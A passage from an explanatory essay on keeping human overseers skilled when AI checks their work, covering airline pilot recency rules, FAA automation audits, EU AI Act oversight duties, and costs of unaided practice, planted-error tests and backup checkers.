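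Airline pilots have a lighter requirement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* rule requires three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline must do three more, supervised by a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, in the magazine *Flying*, calls this a "routine chore" for the relief pilots on international flights.

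Three landings are little evidence of how well a pilot can handle the rest of a flight. The 747 pilots whose navigation was so poor were all working airline pilots, and this rule doesn't require them to navigate without the computer. It also doesn't specify how much of a landing pilots must fly by hand. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualifications* rule for some smaller commercial operators is stricter about hand flying, because it requires the pilot to have been the "sole manipulator of the flight controls".

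In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying. But the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016) found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew manually. Officials estimated that automation was in use 90 per cent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two had analysed their own data on autopilot use.

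Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, encountered. Tests could not reliably replace records of practice. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during them, to avoid making mistakes while being graded. A company that tests its programmers without AI would likewise have to make sure the AI is off.

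The FAA has since published more detailed, non-binding advice for airlines in *Flightpath Management* (2022). It encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It also warns that many of the exercises pilots must fly by hand are so familiar that they may not measure true skill, and recommends adding unexpected scenarios.

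This caution about quotas is reasonable, since nobody has shown how many hours of practice are enough. But an airline that sets no quota still has to find out whether its pilots get enough practice, and the audit shows how easily an airline can encourage practice in general terms without measuring it.

### What European law requires

*Article 26* of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority". It does not say how those people should maintain their competence, and it sets no minimum amount of practice, no periodic test and no procedure for someone whose skills have lapsed.

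"Have" could sensibly be read as a continuing duty, so that an organisation breaks the law if its overseers lose their competence. But without a test, it would be hard to tell when this had happened. According to an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies asked for evidence of competent oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. Such a chart shows who is responsible, but not whether they can still find a fault.

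The Act also requires the makers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* questions how regulators could enforce a duty of awareness, and argues that the focus on makers neglects how a system's design and the workplace contribute to the bias. Awareness would not maintain skill in any case, because a programmer can know that she tends to trust the checker too much and still be unable to find the fault it missed.

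A separate duty on "AI literacy" does not fill the gap. Under the 2026 amendment, as quoted by 9am.works, organisations must support their staff's AI literacy but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Knowing how AI works is also different from knowing how to read a scan or debug a program.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on many high-risk systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Before those dates, a company could record how well its overseers perform without the AI, so that it has a baseline from before they have relied on it for years.

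### What a company could do

In Gan and Gan's model, practice means routine work done by hand. The model does not show whether correcting an AI's output would also count. That depends on how much correction raises later unaided scores. The table compares four steps a company might take.

| Measure | Main cost | Evidence that it preserves skill |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | Lower output during those hours | Fairly good for practice in general, but the amount needed is unknown |
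| Planted errors | Preparing and reviewing the cases | Useful as a test; little direct evidence as practice for experts |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | A short delay on each decision | Weak, since experiments found no reliable gain in learning |
| Written reasons for corrections | Extra time on each correction | Indirect, and nobody has compared them with silent corrections among experts |

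Regular unaided work is the best-supported way to preserve skill, because it uses the whole skill and recent practice predicts how well pilots fly by hand. It may also reduce output less than companies fear. If a programmer produces twice as much with AI and works without it for four of her 40 weekly hours, she produces 5 per cent less than if she used it all week. Even if AI made her ten times as productive, the loss would be only 9 per cent, and it could never exceed 10 per cent, the share of her time she works without AI.

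The practice hours have to involve the skill the company wants to keep. A programmer who can choose her own tasks may spend those hours on easy changes, but in an outage she may have to find a bug from a customer's complaint. The Polish colonoscopy results suggest that even a large amount of unaided work doesn't guarantee that a skill will be preserved.

Planted errors are most useful for measuring how much practice people need. Real errors may be too rare for a good test, and the organisation may never learn about the ones everyone missed. It knows the right answers when it plants the errors itself, as Anthropic did when it inserted dangerous commands into its testers' sessions.

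However, a full test of 200 cases would take one programmer more than 33 hours if each review takes ten minutes. Ten programmers could share the cases and spend a little over three hours each, but the result would describe the team as a whole and could hide one person's decline. The company must also switch off the checker for these cases to measure unaided skill, and keep the planted faults out of the finished product.

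Planted errors might provide practice too, especially if reviewers find out afterwards what they missed. Unlike the pupils who corrected decimal problems, reviewers would not know in advance that something was wrong, so the practice would be harder and they might miss the fault. The company would also have to keep inventing new kinds of fault, or people would learn to recognise the planted ones. The test would still cover only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

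Having reviewers judge a change before they see the AI's answer doesn't take much effort, and it may stop some careless approvals even if they learn little from it. It also records each reviewer's unaided verdicts, so if the company later finds out which changes were faulty, it can calculate her d′. These scores could understate reviewers' ability, because people who expect help may look less carefully, but they would still be more informative than a count of approvals.

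Requiring written reasons for every correction is the hardest measure to justify on present evidence. At five minutes each, 24 explanations a week would take two hours. Many would describe familiar faults, and a busy programmer could have the AI write them for her. A more promising rule would require reasons only when the fault is new to the reviewer. The organisation would tell her about the requirement before she starts reading and have her write without the AI's notes. Her reasons would help colleagues check her judgment, so they could be worth having even if she learned nothing from writing them.

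In a company, I would prioritise unaided work and occasional planted tests over written explanations. Both take a predictable amount of time, and the company can use the test results to decide whether to increase or reduce the practice.

### When something else is cheaper

A company might prepare for an outage better by buying a second checker than by preserving skill. In the model, people working without a checker need 8.31 units of skill to catch 90 per cent of errors. A backup as good as the middle checker would supply 6.25 units, so people would need only 2.06, which is less than the team already has. With a slightly better backup, the company would not need skilled reviewers during an outage. A subscription to another company's checker may well cost less than hundreds of hours of practice.

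The calculation assumes that the backup works when the main checker fails and that the two rely on independent evidence. Gan and Gan point out that a reviewer and a second model may rely on the same incorrect reference material. Two checkers trained on similar code may also miss the same unfamiliar fault. The company can test for this by giving both checkers the same planted errors and counting those that both miss. If the main checker fails because the software has changed in a way it can't handle, the backup may fail for the same reason.

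Pausing work can be cheaper still. If the checker is down for an afternoon, a company that sells accounting software can hold its changes until the next day, so it would make little sense for its programmers to practise all year for such an outage. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and a hospital can postpone a routine scan but not an emergency one. The case for preserving skill is therefore strongest where work must continue and no independent help will arrive in time.

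Once the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect, organisations will have to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think its use may present a risk. If the work continues by hand while the system is suspended, the organisation will need people who can do it.

A plan for outages also doesn't cover everything that overseers do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when an AI fails from detecting its errors while it runs. A company that stops work in every outage no longer needs people who can take over, but it may still need someone to notice when the AI and both checkers have approved a bad change. Skilled staff might also get a failed checker working again sooner, a benefit that Gan and Gan leave out of their illustration.

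Keeping some skill need not cancel the savings from automation. In the simulation, an organisation with the best checker could ensure that its people would catch at least half of all errors in any outage by spending about 15 per cent more than its lowest possible cost. Its total cost would be 0.81 per period, in the model's units, compared with 1.20 for an organisation with the middle checker. These figures exclude the price of the checkers and depend on the assumed costs of practice and training. The guarantee is also modest, since people could still miss up to half the errors in an outage. An organisation that found this unacceptable would have to pay for more skill, find an independent checker, or be ready to stop work.
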